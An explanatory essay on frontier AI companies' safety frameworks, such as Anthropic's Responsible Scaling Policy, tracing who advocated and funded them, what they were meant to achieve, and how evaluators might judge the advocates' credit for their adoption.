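# AI companies' safety frameworks as a measure of success for the advocates and funders behind them

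## What safety frameworks are and who pushed for them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its models for abilities that could cause extreme harm and what it will do if it finds them. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three to publish a framework. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left misinformation, bias and privacy to other work.

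Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also used "responsible scaling policy" as a general term for these frameworks, but it has since switched to "frontier AI safety policy".

A small group of researchers and philanthropic funders wanted AI companies to adopt safety frameworks. Whether their effort achieved anything valuable depends first on what a framework commits a company to.

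### One commitment from start to finish

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before going further. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, illustrates it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) with a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's first RSP covered the same danger.

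A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic set its thresholds by sorting models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It put Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2. The model might give some information relevant to a bioweapon, but either a search engine could supply the same information or the answers were too unreliable to use. A model would reach ASL-3 once access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. The word "substantially" leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion in deciding when a model has reached that level. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of self-replication, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate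 on a list of tasks. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not lower its level, because someone who stole the model could cheaply train the refusals away. Karnofsky sets the threshold where a malicious actor with the model's advice would have a substantial chance of success, and he found Anthropic's wording similar in spirit but less specific.

Nobody can test for this ability directly. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment that would give determined amateurs a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a real weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Companies instead use substitutes, most often chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be.

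Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that effective compute would have to grow another sixfold before a model became dangerous. A model that just missed the threshold at one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, reaching two-thirds of the dangerous level. This safeguard works only if Anthropic has estimated the sixfold margin correctly, and the company conceded that no one can yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

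A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk, such as filters against misuse or protection of a model against theft. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic committed to securing its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) so well that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only if world-class experts, after spending dozens of hours on each subject, failed to get seriously useful weapons help from it. After release, automated filters would monitor for misuse.

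If a test triggered a warning before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests, revise the policy and restart. Otherwise, it would train no further until it had defined the next safety level and put the matching security in place. If the model already had the dangerous capabilities the test was meant to warn about, the chief executive and the head of information security would meet immediately to decide whether to delete it. Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

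Safety frameworks can include an escape clause, which lets a company depart from a commitment, for example if competitors do not keep a similar one. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a broader clause. Under it, a developer could in some scenarios continue its work if it found its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other remedies, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

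Anthropic's board could also amend the whole policy, and has done so several times, most heavily in version 3.0 of February 2026. Assessing any framework therefore requires checking both adherence (whether the company did what its framework said at the time) and durability (whether the commitment is still in force when it would constrain the company).

### From the White House to the Paris summit

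On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including a promise to test whether models could copy themselves. Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September. It said at the time that its ASL-2 measures overlapped significantly with what it had promised the White House, so most of what was new was in ASL-3 and the promise to pause. On 26 September METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general account of what a good policy should contain: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability, which a single if-then commitment lacks, covers how outsiders can verify that the company is keeping its word and how to prevent rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

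The British government was promoting a similar idea, which it called "responsible capability scaling", and participants discussed it at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop one further only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It also set thresholds, called "critical capability levels", but as Karnofsky pointed out, the company would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

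Later that month the practice spread beyond those three. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, promising governments that they would publish frameworks focused on severe risks (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies chose their own thresholds for intolerable risk. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to name these thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

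They also accepted a deadline, the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Such a deadline can act as a forcing function, a public target that makes a company do work it would otherwise have put off. Four more companies signed later, and the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted twelve published frameworks. In keeping that count, METR acts as an outside tracker, an organisation independent of the companies that records or grades their commitments and conduct. METR also proposed the idea, which matters when its descriptions of the field are used as evidence.

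### The advocates and who paid them

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems behave as people intend, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Anthropic credited the team with originating the idea of responsible scaling and leading its development. The team credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, also counts the UK government among the pioneers, and philanthropic grants don't explain the government's interest.

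Karnofsky links the advocates to their best-known funder, Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded and ran. Now called Coefficient Giving, it advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on their giving. In May 2023 it told its newsletter readers that he was taking three months' leave to research safety standards that could prevent AI labs from deploying dangerous systems (Open Philanthropy 2023). He then left the chief executive's job to work on AI full time and, by his own account, spent some of that time privately encouraging companies to adopt if-then commitments. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he works on the RSP. Fortune (2025) reported the hire and noted that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He has therefore worked on the same idea as a funder, an advocate and a company employee. His explanations of it remain among the clearest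 in print, but evidence from people with less at stake should count for more in judging whether it worked.

The recorded payments are smaller and less direct than these ties might suggest. Open Philanthropy lists two general support grants to ARC. The first was for $265,000 in March 2022. The second was for $1,250,000 and, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022), was made that November to cover two years. In both cases, Open Philanthropy described ARC's work as research on aligning AI and did not mention evaluations or company policies. ARC Evals was part of ARC for about half of the second grant's term, so some of the money may well have supported it. But a general support grant is weak evidence that the funder meant to fund safety frameworks in particular.

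Open Philanthropy, the funder, also did not claim credit for company frameworks when it had an obvious chance. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Berger (2024), listed the UK summit, the US executive order on AI and a dialogue between American and Chinese scientists as things its AI grantees had contributed to, but did not include the frameworks.

METR's largest announced grant came after the first companies had adopted frameworks. The Audacious Project, a funding collective housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR reported its share as about $17 million in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024). By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks, and the Seoul signatories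 had made their promise. The money could help pay for the tests that frameworks rely on, but it cannot have caused the first frameworks.

METR describes the Audacious grant as its first funding on an institutional scale. METR's list of named supporters does not include Open Philanthropy, though it ends with "many others". METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. That rule is fairly new. In an earlier appeal for donations, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees within limits.

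The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group with roots at Oxford University, has closer ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists a 2020 grant for GovAI through Oxford, and earlier grants in 2017 and 2018 for the work of its founder, Allan Dafoe. The purpose was partly to find out which AI policy goals would be worth achieving. The same list includes a 2017 grant to OpenAI, so Open Philanthropy had funded one of the companies as well as people advising on how to govern them.

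### Why funders judge such work by its intermediate steps

These funders ultimately want to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody can directly observe whether their work has prevented one. If ten years pass without an AI-assisted pandemic, the safeguards may have worked, no model may have been capable of helping, or nobody may have tried. Only a disaster would give a clear result, and funders need to judge their progress before then. So a funder writes down a theory of change, which lists the steps that should lead from a grant to its intended benefit, and looks for milestones, the observable steps that can serve as proxies for that benefit.

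Open Philanthropy's model of such a chain comes from nuclear security. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. The task force wrote a report, its authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and the senators introduced a law to pay for dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Every step left evidence, including warheads that an inspector could count. An AI safety framework offers similar early steps, but no final result that can be counted the way the warheads could.

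A milestone can also point the wrong way. Open Philanthropy wrote that for many goals in AI policy it did not know whether success would help or harm, and it showed with invented numbers what that doubt costs. Take a grant of $1 million with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. Now move 20 points of probability from "nothing" to a loss of 100 units:

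0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20

The chance of success is the same as before, but each unit now costs $50,000. The worry applies to frameworks. METR acknowledged in 2023 that if careful companies slow down to keep their promises while careless ones continue, adopting frameworks could fail to reduce the risk or even raise it.

Applied to frameworks, the chain looks like this.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
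|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money for an organisation | General support for ARC, 2022 |
| Activity | The work the organisation does | ARC Evals designs tests and advises Anthropic |
| Output | What that work directly produces | A public account of what a good policy contains |
| Outcome | What other people then do differently | A company tests a model, strengthens security or delays a release |
| Final impact | The good that justified the grant | A lower chance of catastrophe |

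A company's published framework could count as either an outcome or an output. For METR, it is an outcome, because METR controls its own reports but not what Anthropic's board approves, and a company that binds itself in public does so voluntarily. For someone concerned with the models themselves, it is an output, a document that may or may not change how the company trains and releases them. Anthropic's first RSP supports both readings. Its ASL-2 commitments largely described measures the company already had or had already promised, but Anthropic expected the ASL-3 commitments to require substantial effort, investment and planning.

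A funder who counts the publication of a safety framework as an outcome can report success on the day the document appears. Counting it as an output is slower and less flattering, because the funder still has to find out whether the company ran the tests and built the safeguards. But it fits these frameworks better, since the safeguards, not the document, would have to stop someone from stealing a model or using it to build a bomb.

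## What adoption was supposed to achieve

Whether a published framework is a real milestone depends on what its advocates expected it to achieve. Their writing from 2023 and 2024, when many companies were still deciding what to publish, is better evidence of those aims than their later writing. By 2026 they knew how the first few years had gone, and knowing a result tends to change how people remember their aims.

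### What the advocates wrote at the time

The definition of a responsible scaling policy included a stopping rule from the start. In September 2023 METR defined such a policy partly by the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to deploy a model or scale up further until the company's protections improved.

On its website, METR adds that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual, but that it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It calls the policies a first step that companies could take themselves. METR probably wrote these sentences after the page's date of 26 September 2023, because a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, opens differently. That copy, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, calls the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the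 risk of major catastrophes, and its opening has no warning about voluntary commitments. METR may have changed the opening in response to requests like that of a critic who had asked Karnofsky for one that more clearly separated a company's promises from a proposal for government policy.

METR returned to the hope for regulation after the opening, describing the policies as a first step toward stricter rules and norms based on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do.

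METR's escape clause, which covered the case of rivals rushing ahead, also served the goal of regulation. A company first had to exhaust other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation. If it then went ahead, it had to keep working with governments on immediate limits on every developer, including itself. It also had to admit clearly to its staff, its board and the authorities that the danger was immediate and that its own models were part of it. The company would continue testing and working on safeguards, since a company with good enough safeguards would never have to make that admission.

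Under the clause, a company could leave its commitment only by telling its government that it was building something unsafe. This would give regulators a reason to act, so under METR's plan even a commitment that a company could not keep would have been useful.

In a 2023 essay, Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause AI development immediately if it were up to him, though he was less certain about a partial pause. He saw the policies as a good compromise with people who disagreed with him about the risks. Someone who doubts that dangerous models are coming can still agree that a company should stop if it finds it has built one. Karnofsky expected this conditional position to attract much broader support than an immediate pause, and that support to make well-designed and well-enforced regulation easier to get.

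In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he described a firm commitment by the company to delay deployment or development if necessary until the safeguards are in place. But he shared METR's worry about irresponsible rivals, and suggested that early voluntary commitments could allow a company to stop adhering if a rival that ignored them was close to building more capable models.

That sample wording is much easier to invoke than METR's. It requires a company only to consider what its rivals are doing, whereas METR also asked the company to try everything else first and to admit that its own work was unsafe. Karnofsky referred readers to METR for more detailed language, but a company could have adopted his short version and kept the escape clause without having to make that admission.

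### The dispute of 2023

Supporters disagreed about how to present the idea. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic employee argued that advocates of an AI pause were building useful public support but lacked a coherent policy. He wrote that good responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could fill that gap and were basically necessary as a first step. On this view, adopting a framework meant agreeing to pause under stated conditions.

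Another supporter put more weight on government. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that voluntary action by companies wasn't enough and that, if the risk was large, the realistic answer was regulation and eventually international action. Governments might require new protective measures before a company trained a model larger than any existing one. Some of those measures, such as better risk evaluations or information security, could take a long time to develop. Governments might also limit how fast the effective computing power behind frontier models could grow, which would give society more time to adapt and make surprises less likely. The author expected company policies to help bring about such rules.

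Some of the criticism was about the name. The word "responsible" assumes that a company following the policy is scaling responsibly, which is what a critic would want to test. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* suggested several replacements, including "Conditional Pause Commitments", which would have made the promise to stop much harder to overlook or quietly drop.

The same review quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong. Many of his concerns were about the term itself, but he also saw something of a motte-and-bailey, in which people argue for an ambitious claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. Supporters were praising a general idea when there was about one real example of it. A framework's value depends on its thresholds and safeguards, so enthusiasm for the idea couldn't show that any company's version was good.

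Other critics called the policies poor risk management or feared that governments would accept them in place of regulation. One told Karnofsky that he could hardly call the policies a "robustly good" compromise when they had met such strong pushback, at least until he changed them to address the main objections. This is a fair criticism of his coalition argument, because the plan needed people with different views of AI risk to unite around conditional commitments, and some of those most worried about AI did not.

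The two sides also disagreed about where to direct effort. In 2026, one critic recalled that he and many others had wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and that they should limit the computing power used to train models. Most of the field instead put its resources into tests for the "if" and company commitments for the "then". The critic estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved to these plans. Another participant thought this estimate was too high, since many researchers were working directly on making models safer. Nobody produced data that would settle the disagreement.

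Karnofsky agreed that there had been far less political will to slow AI than he had hoped, but he thought this was even worse news for people who had wanted an immediate pause. He had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs. If he is right, the advocates of frameworks gave up little by choosing the more modest approach. The critic replied that support for a slowdown had turned out about as he had expected in 2023, or slightly better.

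### The goals as Anthropic and Karnofsky restated them

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP. Karnofsky, who had led the work on it, published his own account of the original goals the same day. He said he was speaking for himself, not for METR or Anthropic. He was also explaining a change he had pushed for over about a year, so he had an interest in showing that it was consistent with what came before.

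One of the three goals Karnofsky gave was to create a forcing function. If a company has said that training a certain model would be unsafe without certain safeguards, it should work hard to have them ready. He thought this could work without an unbreakable promise, as long as the company would find it embarrassing to miss a standard it had publicly linked to safety.

He also wanted company practice to serve as a testbed for regulation. Once several major developers had adopted a safeguard or called it important, governments would find it politically and practically easier to require it. Company practice would be the minimum that regulation built on if political will was strong, but it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak.

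Karnofsky's remaining goal was shared knowledge of the risks. Many people were already interested in testing models for dangerous abilities. He hoped frameworks would lead them to connect each ability to a specific way of causing harm, and would make it more widely known whether models were becoming dangerous.

He also said that a substantial voluntary pause without regulation behind it had not been a core goal. A few developers with a large lead might conceivably slow down somewhat, but this had never been a major part of the hope. He recalled that many people in 2023 had assumed such a pause was a core goal and criticised the effort as unrealistic.

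In its own announcement, Anthropic described a theory of change with four parts:

- **An internal forcing function.** Staff would treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and would therefore make faster progress on them.
- **A "race to the top".** Other companies would introduce similar policies, which could become industry standards or inform laws.
- **Consensus about risks.** When a model reached an important threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.
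- **Help with later safeguards.** Some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to build. Anthropic hoped that governments would see the danger by then and cooperate.

The first three parts overlap heavily with Karnofsky's goals. Anthropic's fourth part was more demanding, because it made the later stages of the policy depend on governments that had made no promises. If they didn't act in time, Anthropic would face requirements it had always suspected it couldn't meet alone. Karnofsky, by contrast, did not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem or count better coordination among the key goals of these policies.

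### Whether the later account matches the earlier texts

Karnofsky's restatement matches the older documents most closely on regulation. He had linked conditional commitments to regulation in 2023, other supporters had done the same, and METR had called its policies a first step toward stricter rules. An assessment would be unfair to all of them if it treated the aim of bringing about regulation as a later addition.

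The goal of shared knowledge has changed more. In 2023 Karnofsky hoped for wide agreement that pausing under certain conditions would be good. In 2026 he described the aim as agreement about risks and possible safeguards. The newer goal is easier to meet, because people can agree that a model is dangerous, and even on how to safeguard it, without agreeing that anyone should pause.

The pressure on companies to build safeguards has also become softer. In his 2024 paper, companies had to have the safeguards in place and would delay development if necessary. In the 2026 version, the pressure comes mainly from the fear of embarrassment. The two versions are compatible as long as a company fears embarrassment enough to build the safeguards. They diverge when a safeguard is very expensive, because a company might then prefer some embarrassment to a long delay.

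Karnofsky openly revised his view of METR's escape clause. He still believed that responsible companies shouldn't slow down alone when others won't, but he would now tone down the requirement to declare an immediate and unacceptable danger. He thought METR's wording relied on overestimates of both what tests could reveal and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position can't honestly make the declaration METR had in mind, and without it the clause loses the part that was supposed to help regulators.

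The sharpest disagreement was about pausing. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would keep the company from giving in to temptation later, like Ulysses tied to the mast. He said none of them had told him that the commitment depended on other companies adopting similar policies. At most, they had said Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what worked. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed to him consistent over the years.

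Another reader disputed even that, citing the line in the 2024 paper about delaying development if necessary. The reader admitted that Karnofsky hadn't explicitly promised a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read the line as having an unstated exception for any company whose rivals weren't delaying too. But later in the same paper, Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause for that case.

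A third objection was that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the if-then structure. The reader who raised it said some had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. His reply has some force against the reports of private conversations, which outsiders can't check, but less against Anthropic's published policy.

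Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised a pause in training if security fell behind. One reader took it to mean that Anthropic would stop scaling if its tests suggested that a model had reached ASL-3 or soon would, which was a natural reading. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that the RSP had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But the exception in version 1.0 was for an extreme emergency, a far narrower case than competitors having weaker policies. Anthropic could also amend the whole policy, and one critic objected that a promise the company could change at any time was hardly a commitment.

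Karnofsky acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself to a unilateral pause, and he accepted part of the blame on the company's behalf. His restatement is therefore fairly reliable about what he hoped for, but less reliable about what the company had led others to expect. His plan didn't necessarily fail because no industry-wide pause followed adoption. But a company that reached its own stopping point and carried on would have broken its word, whatever the advocates had privately hoped.

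### Who counts adoption as a success

A funder that considered framework adoption one of its achievements would probably mention it in an annual review. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has had three good opportunities to do so. In his review of 2023, Berger did not mention the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published, but he included a public statement, organised by a grantee, the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also thought that policymakers would have been slower to act without the funder's early work in the field.

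A year later, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) named programmes that train AI safety researchers as the main AI success. He also mentioned about $25 million for better tests of what AI agents can do, and said OpenAI, Anthropic and two governments were already using some of the tests. He listed "effective industry self-governance" among the things grantees were working on, but claimed no results for it. He called progress on policy disappointing, citing a vetoed California bill and a Paris summit that had sidelined safety.

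In the same review, Berger reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had said their models were approaching risk thresholds for helping to design biological weapons. He presented this as news about the danger and took no credit for the thresholds. But it is a small example of what Karnofsky meant by shared knowledge, because someone outside the companies was using their thresholds to judge how risky AI had become.

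Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the funder's AI achievement as having jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security from 2015 onward, by supporting researchers and organisations that went on to do important work. For farm animals, by contrast, the funder claimed to have improved more than 3 billion lives, largely by getting corporations to commit to better conditions in their supply chains. The previous year's review credited a single grantee with 141 new cage-free commitments and 13 commitments on broiler chickens.

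So this funder does count a company's promise as an achievement, and it did so in a list that doesn't mention AI companies' promises. The reason may be that a cage-free pledge names a change an inspector can look for on a farm, while an AI framework mostly describes what a company will do if something happens. A company that makes a cage-free pledge still might not make the change. Even for animals, the funder assumes that reforms will stay in place when it projects another 10 billion improved lives over the next decade.

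The funder may have been silent for other reasons. Its recorded grants to the advocates were for general support, so it may have thought that others deserved credit for the frameworks. It may also have doubted that the frameworks were achieving enough. One of its AI grantmakers has written that the companies' safety and security precautions are inadequate and that the companies need substantial regulation. In its 2026 letter, the funder said it had no single theory of change for making AI go well, which makes it harder to judge how much any one milestone matters. None of this shows that the funder considered adoption a failure.

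Coefficient Giving is still interested in company policy. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, it has invited proposals for practices that frontier companies could adopt voluntarily or under legal requirements, including "if-then commitments" and red lines for scaling. But its public emphasis has remained on other work. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million in AI safety commitments in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The grants highlighted there are for alignment research, technical safety and tracking AI progress, and none concern company frameworks. The funder's page for its *Navigating Transformative AI* fund lists governance aims but doesn't present the adoption of frameworks as a win.

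METR has the best claim to have started companies' safety frameworks, but it is modest about them in public. Its *Progress Report* (2025), written for donors and covering September to November of that year, said that METR had continued to help companies develop their policies. It classed this advice as an "opportunistic" project alongside three main areas of work. Those areas were assessing risk across the industry, measuring what models can do and finding out how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. METR told donors that each of these areas could use about $5 million in 2026. It did not cite the number of companies with frameworks as evidence of its success.

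This may reflect a change in METR's emphasis. In 2026 a METR staff member described its main purpose as preventing the world from being taken by surprise by an AI catastrophe. The staff member thought this had been fairly constant, but wouldn't have been surprised to find that METR had once put more weight on conditional commitments, as it did in its 2023 post.

Anthropic made the clearest claim of success. It said that its RSP had pushed it to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind about eight. Anthropic also said that the principles behind these voluntary standards had helped to inform early AI laws. It was more critical of the rest of its plan, saying that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to create much consensus about risk and that governments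 had moved slowly. Karnofsky saw a partial success in Anthropic's defences against misuse and a mixed record on security.

The strongest public defender of adoption is therefore Anthropic, which adopted a framework itself, while the philanthropic funder most likely to have backed it doesn't list adoption as a success. Anthropic knows better than anyone else what happened inside the company, but it also benefits if people believe its policy made the whole industry safer. Its claims about other companies and about governments need outside evidence.

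### What success and failure would look like

Each stated goal implies something an outsider could look for. A conditional pause belongs with these goals because Anthropic promised one in writing, although Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

| Goal | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing function inside a company | The company builds a safeguard earlier or better than it otherwise would have, and staff can trace the work to the framework | The company reaches a threshold without the safeguard, or weakens the requirement as the threshold approaches |
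| Race to the top | Competitors adopt comparable thresholds and safeguards | Competitors publish vaguer policies, or companies loosen theirs to match the weakest |
| Testbed for regulation | A law requires a practice that companies first tried under their frameworks | Governments pass no such law, or accept voluntary policies instead |
| Shared knowledge of risk | Test results change what people outside the company believe about a model's danger | Results remain ambiguous, and a company's announcement that it has reached a threshold changes few minds |
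| Government help with later safeguards | Governments help to build the hardest safeguards, or require them of every developer, before models need them | Models approach the highest thresholds while each company is still acting alone |
| Conditional pause | A company stops until its safeguards are ready, or openly invokes an escape clause and explains the danger | A company continues past its own stopping point, or removes the rule before it applies |

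## How much of the adoption advocates can claim

Anthropic, METR and Karnofsky have each described their part in getting companies to adopt safety frameworks. Their accounts can all be true, because adoption can have several causes, but the three cannot each take full credit. An evaluator has to work out how much of the adoption would not have happened without each of them.

### How evaluators assign credit

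The basic method is a counterfactual comparison between what happened and what would have happened if the advocates had done nothing. A company might have published a framework anyway. If it would have published the same one a year later, the advocates can claim credit for having it a year earlier. If it would have published a weaker one at the same time, they can claim credit for the difference in strength. Advocates who say only that they got a company to adopt a framework are assuming that it would otherwise have done nothing, which gives them the most credit possible.

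Nobody can observe what companies would have done without the advocates, so evaluators have to infer it. In process tracing, they list the competing explanations and look for evidence they would expect under only one of them. Timing can rule out an explanation. METR's Audacious Project grant, for example, cannot explain the first three frameworks because it came after them. But the fact that an advocate's work came before a framework is weak evidence that it caused the framework, because many people were working on AI policy in 2023. Board minutes recording that the directors approved a policy because of METR's draft would be far stronger evidence, though their absence would mean little, since companies rarely publish their minutes.

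The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose an evaluator thinks a company is equally likely to have copied a rival or to have had its own plan. The evaluator then finds a memo of a kind that would exist in 60% of cases of copying but only 20% of cases of independent planning. The odds of copying rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% probability. If the memo were equally likely in both cases, the odds would not change.

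Contribution analysis leads to a more modest claim. The evaluator sets out the steps from the advocates' work to the result, checks that each one happened, and considers what else could have caused the result. If the steps are confirmed and the other causes can't fully explain the result, the evaluator concludes that the advocates were one cause among several, without necessarily quantifying their share.

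It is difficult to tell how much advocates contributed to a political outcome. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt compare the large American campaigns for health care reform, which passed in 2010, and for a climate bill that had similarly elaborate backing but never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mainly luck. They also argue that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation, and that all advocates have strong incentives to overstate their importance.

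Teles and Schmitt would rather judge an organisation over many years than assign it credit for one victory. One of their methods is to ask people in the field whose work they respect, but they warn that leaders with close personal ties tend to rate each other too generously. This is a serious problem for AI safety frameworks, where many of the people involved know each other well. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* takes a more structured approach and scores a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing. The advocates of frameworks had both in late 2023, when the British government was promoting a similar idea and preparing a summit, so some of their success came from good timing.

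### Anthropic

Advocates have the strongest case for credit at Anthropic. Karnofsky says that in 2023 he worked with METR to develop and pitch the basic idea behind these frameworks. The timing fits, since Open Philanthropy announced his leave to research safety standards about four months before Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy (RSP). The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Coordinated Pausing* noted that METR had recently announced plans to research RSPs. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get such policies adopted.

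The best evidence for the advocates' influence is that Anthropic credited the ARC Evals team (now METR) with originating the idea. A company usually gains more by claiming an idea than by crediting someone else, so this is stronger evidence than METR's own statement that it prototyped the approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. But Anthropic also benefited from giving credit, because the involvement of an outside nonprofit made its policy look more credible.

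Anthropic would probably have published a safety policy without the advocates, given how much its ASL-2 commitments overlapped with its earlier promises to the White House. The advocates can more plausibly claim credit for the parts that went beyond those promises, especially the link between capability thresholds and a pause in training. If so, they made the policy stronger and perhaps brought it about sooner.

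Open Philanthropy's contribution is harder to see in its grant records. Karnofsky, a co-founder, did not leave until April 2024, so he was still connected to the funder while promoting the first frameworks. His time may have mattered more than either of its grants to ARC. But he was speaking for himself, and an evaluator would have to decide whether work he did while on leave, and then in a role outside grantmaking, counts as the funder's.

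### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Both published theirs later, but the order would be the same if they had been working on their own plans, or if METR and Karnofsky had persuaded them directly.

In a document for the UK summit in November 2023, OpenAI described its own plan, which it called a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It said it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because better algorithms could make a model much more capable without a significant increase in scale. The summit was about six weeks after Anthropic published its RSP. A company of OpenAI's size could have started and named its own policy in that time, but OpenAI may well have begun earlier.

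The same explanation shows that OpenAI knew about responsible scaling, but not whether it learned of it from Anthropic or from METR. METR says it has worked with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, on pilot risk assessments, and Karnofsky has said he privately encouraged companies to adopt if-then commitments. So the advocates could have reached OpenAI and Google DeepMind without going through Anthropic.

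OpenAI's framework rated each category of risk separately, whereas Anthropic's gave a model one overall safety level, which suggests that OpenAI did not simply copy Anthropic's text. But both companies tied stronger precautions to dangerous capabilities, which was the advocates' main idea. Anthropic's example probably put some pressure on OpenAI to publish, but there is little evidence that OpenAI would have had no framework without it.

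Anthropic's claim is weaker for Google DeepMind, which published its framework eight months after Anthropic, in the same month as the Seoul summit. OpenAI also had a framework by then, so a company without one would have stood out whether or not it was following Anthropic. A Google DeepMind draft from before September 2023 would support the view that it planned its framework independently, and an internal memo recommending that it match Anthropic would support the "race to the top". Without either, the summit is at least as plausible a trigger as Anthropic's example.

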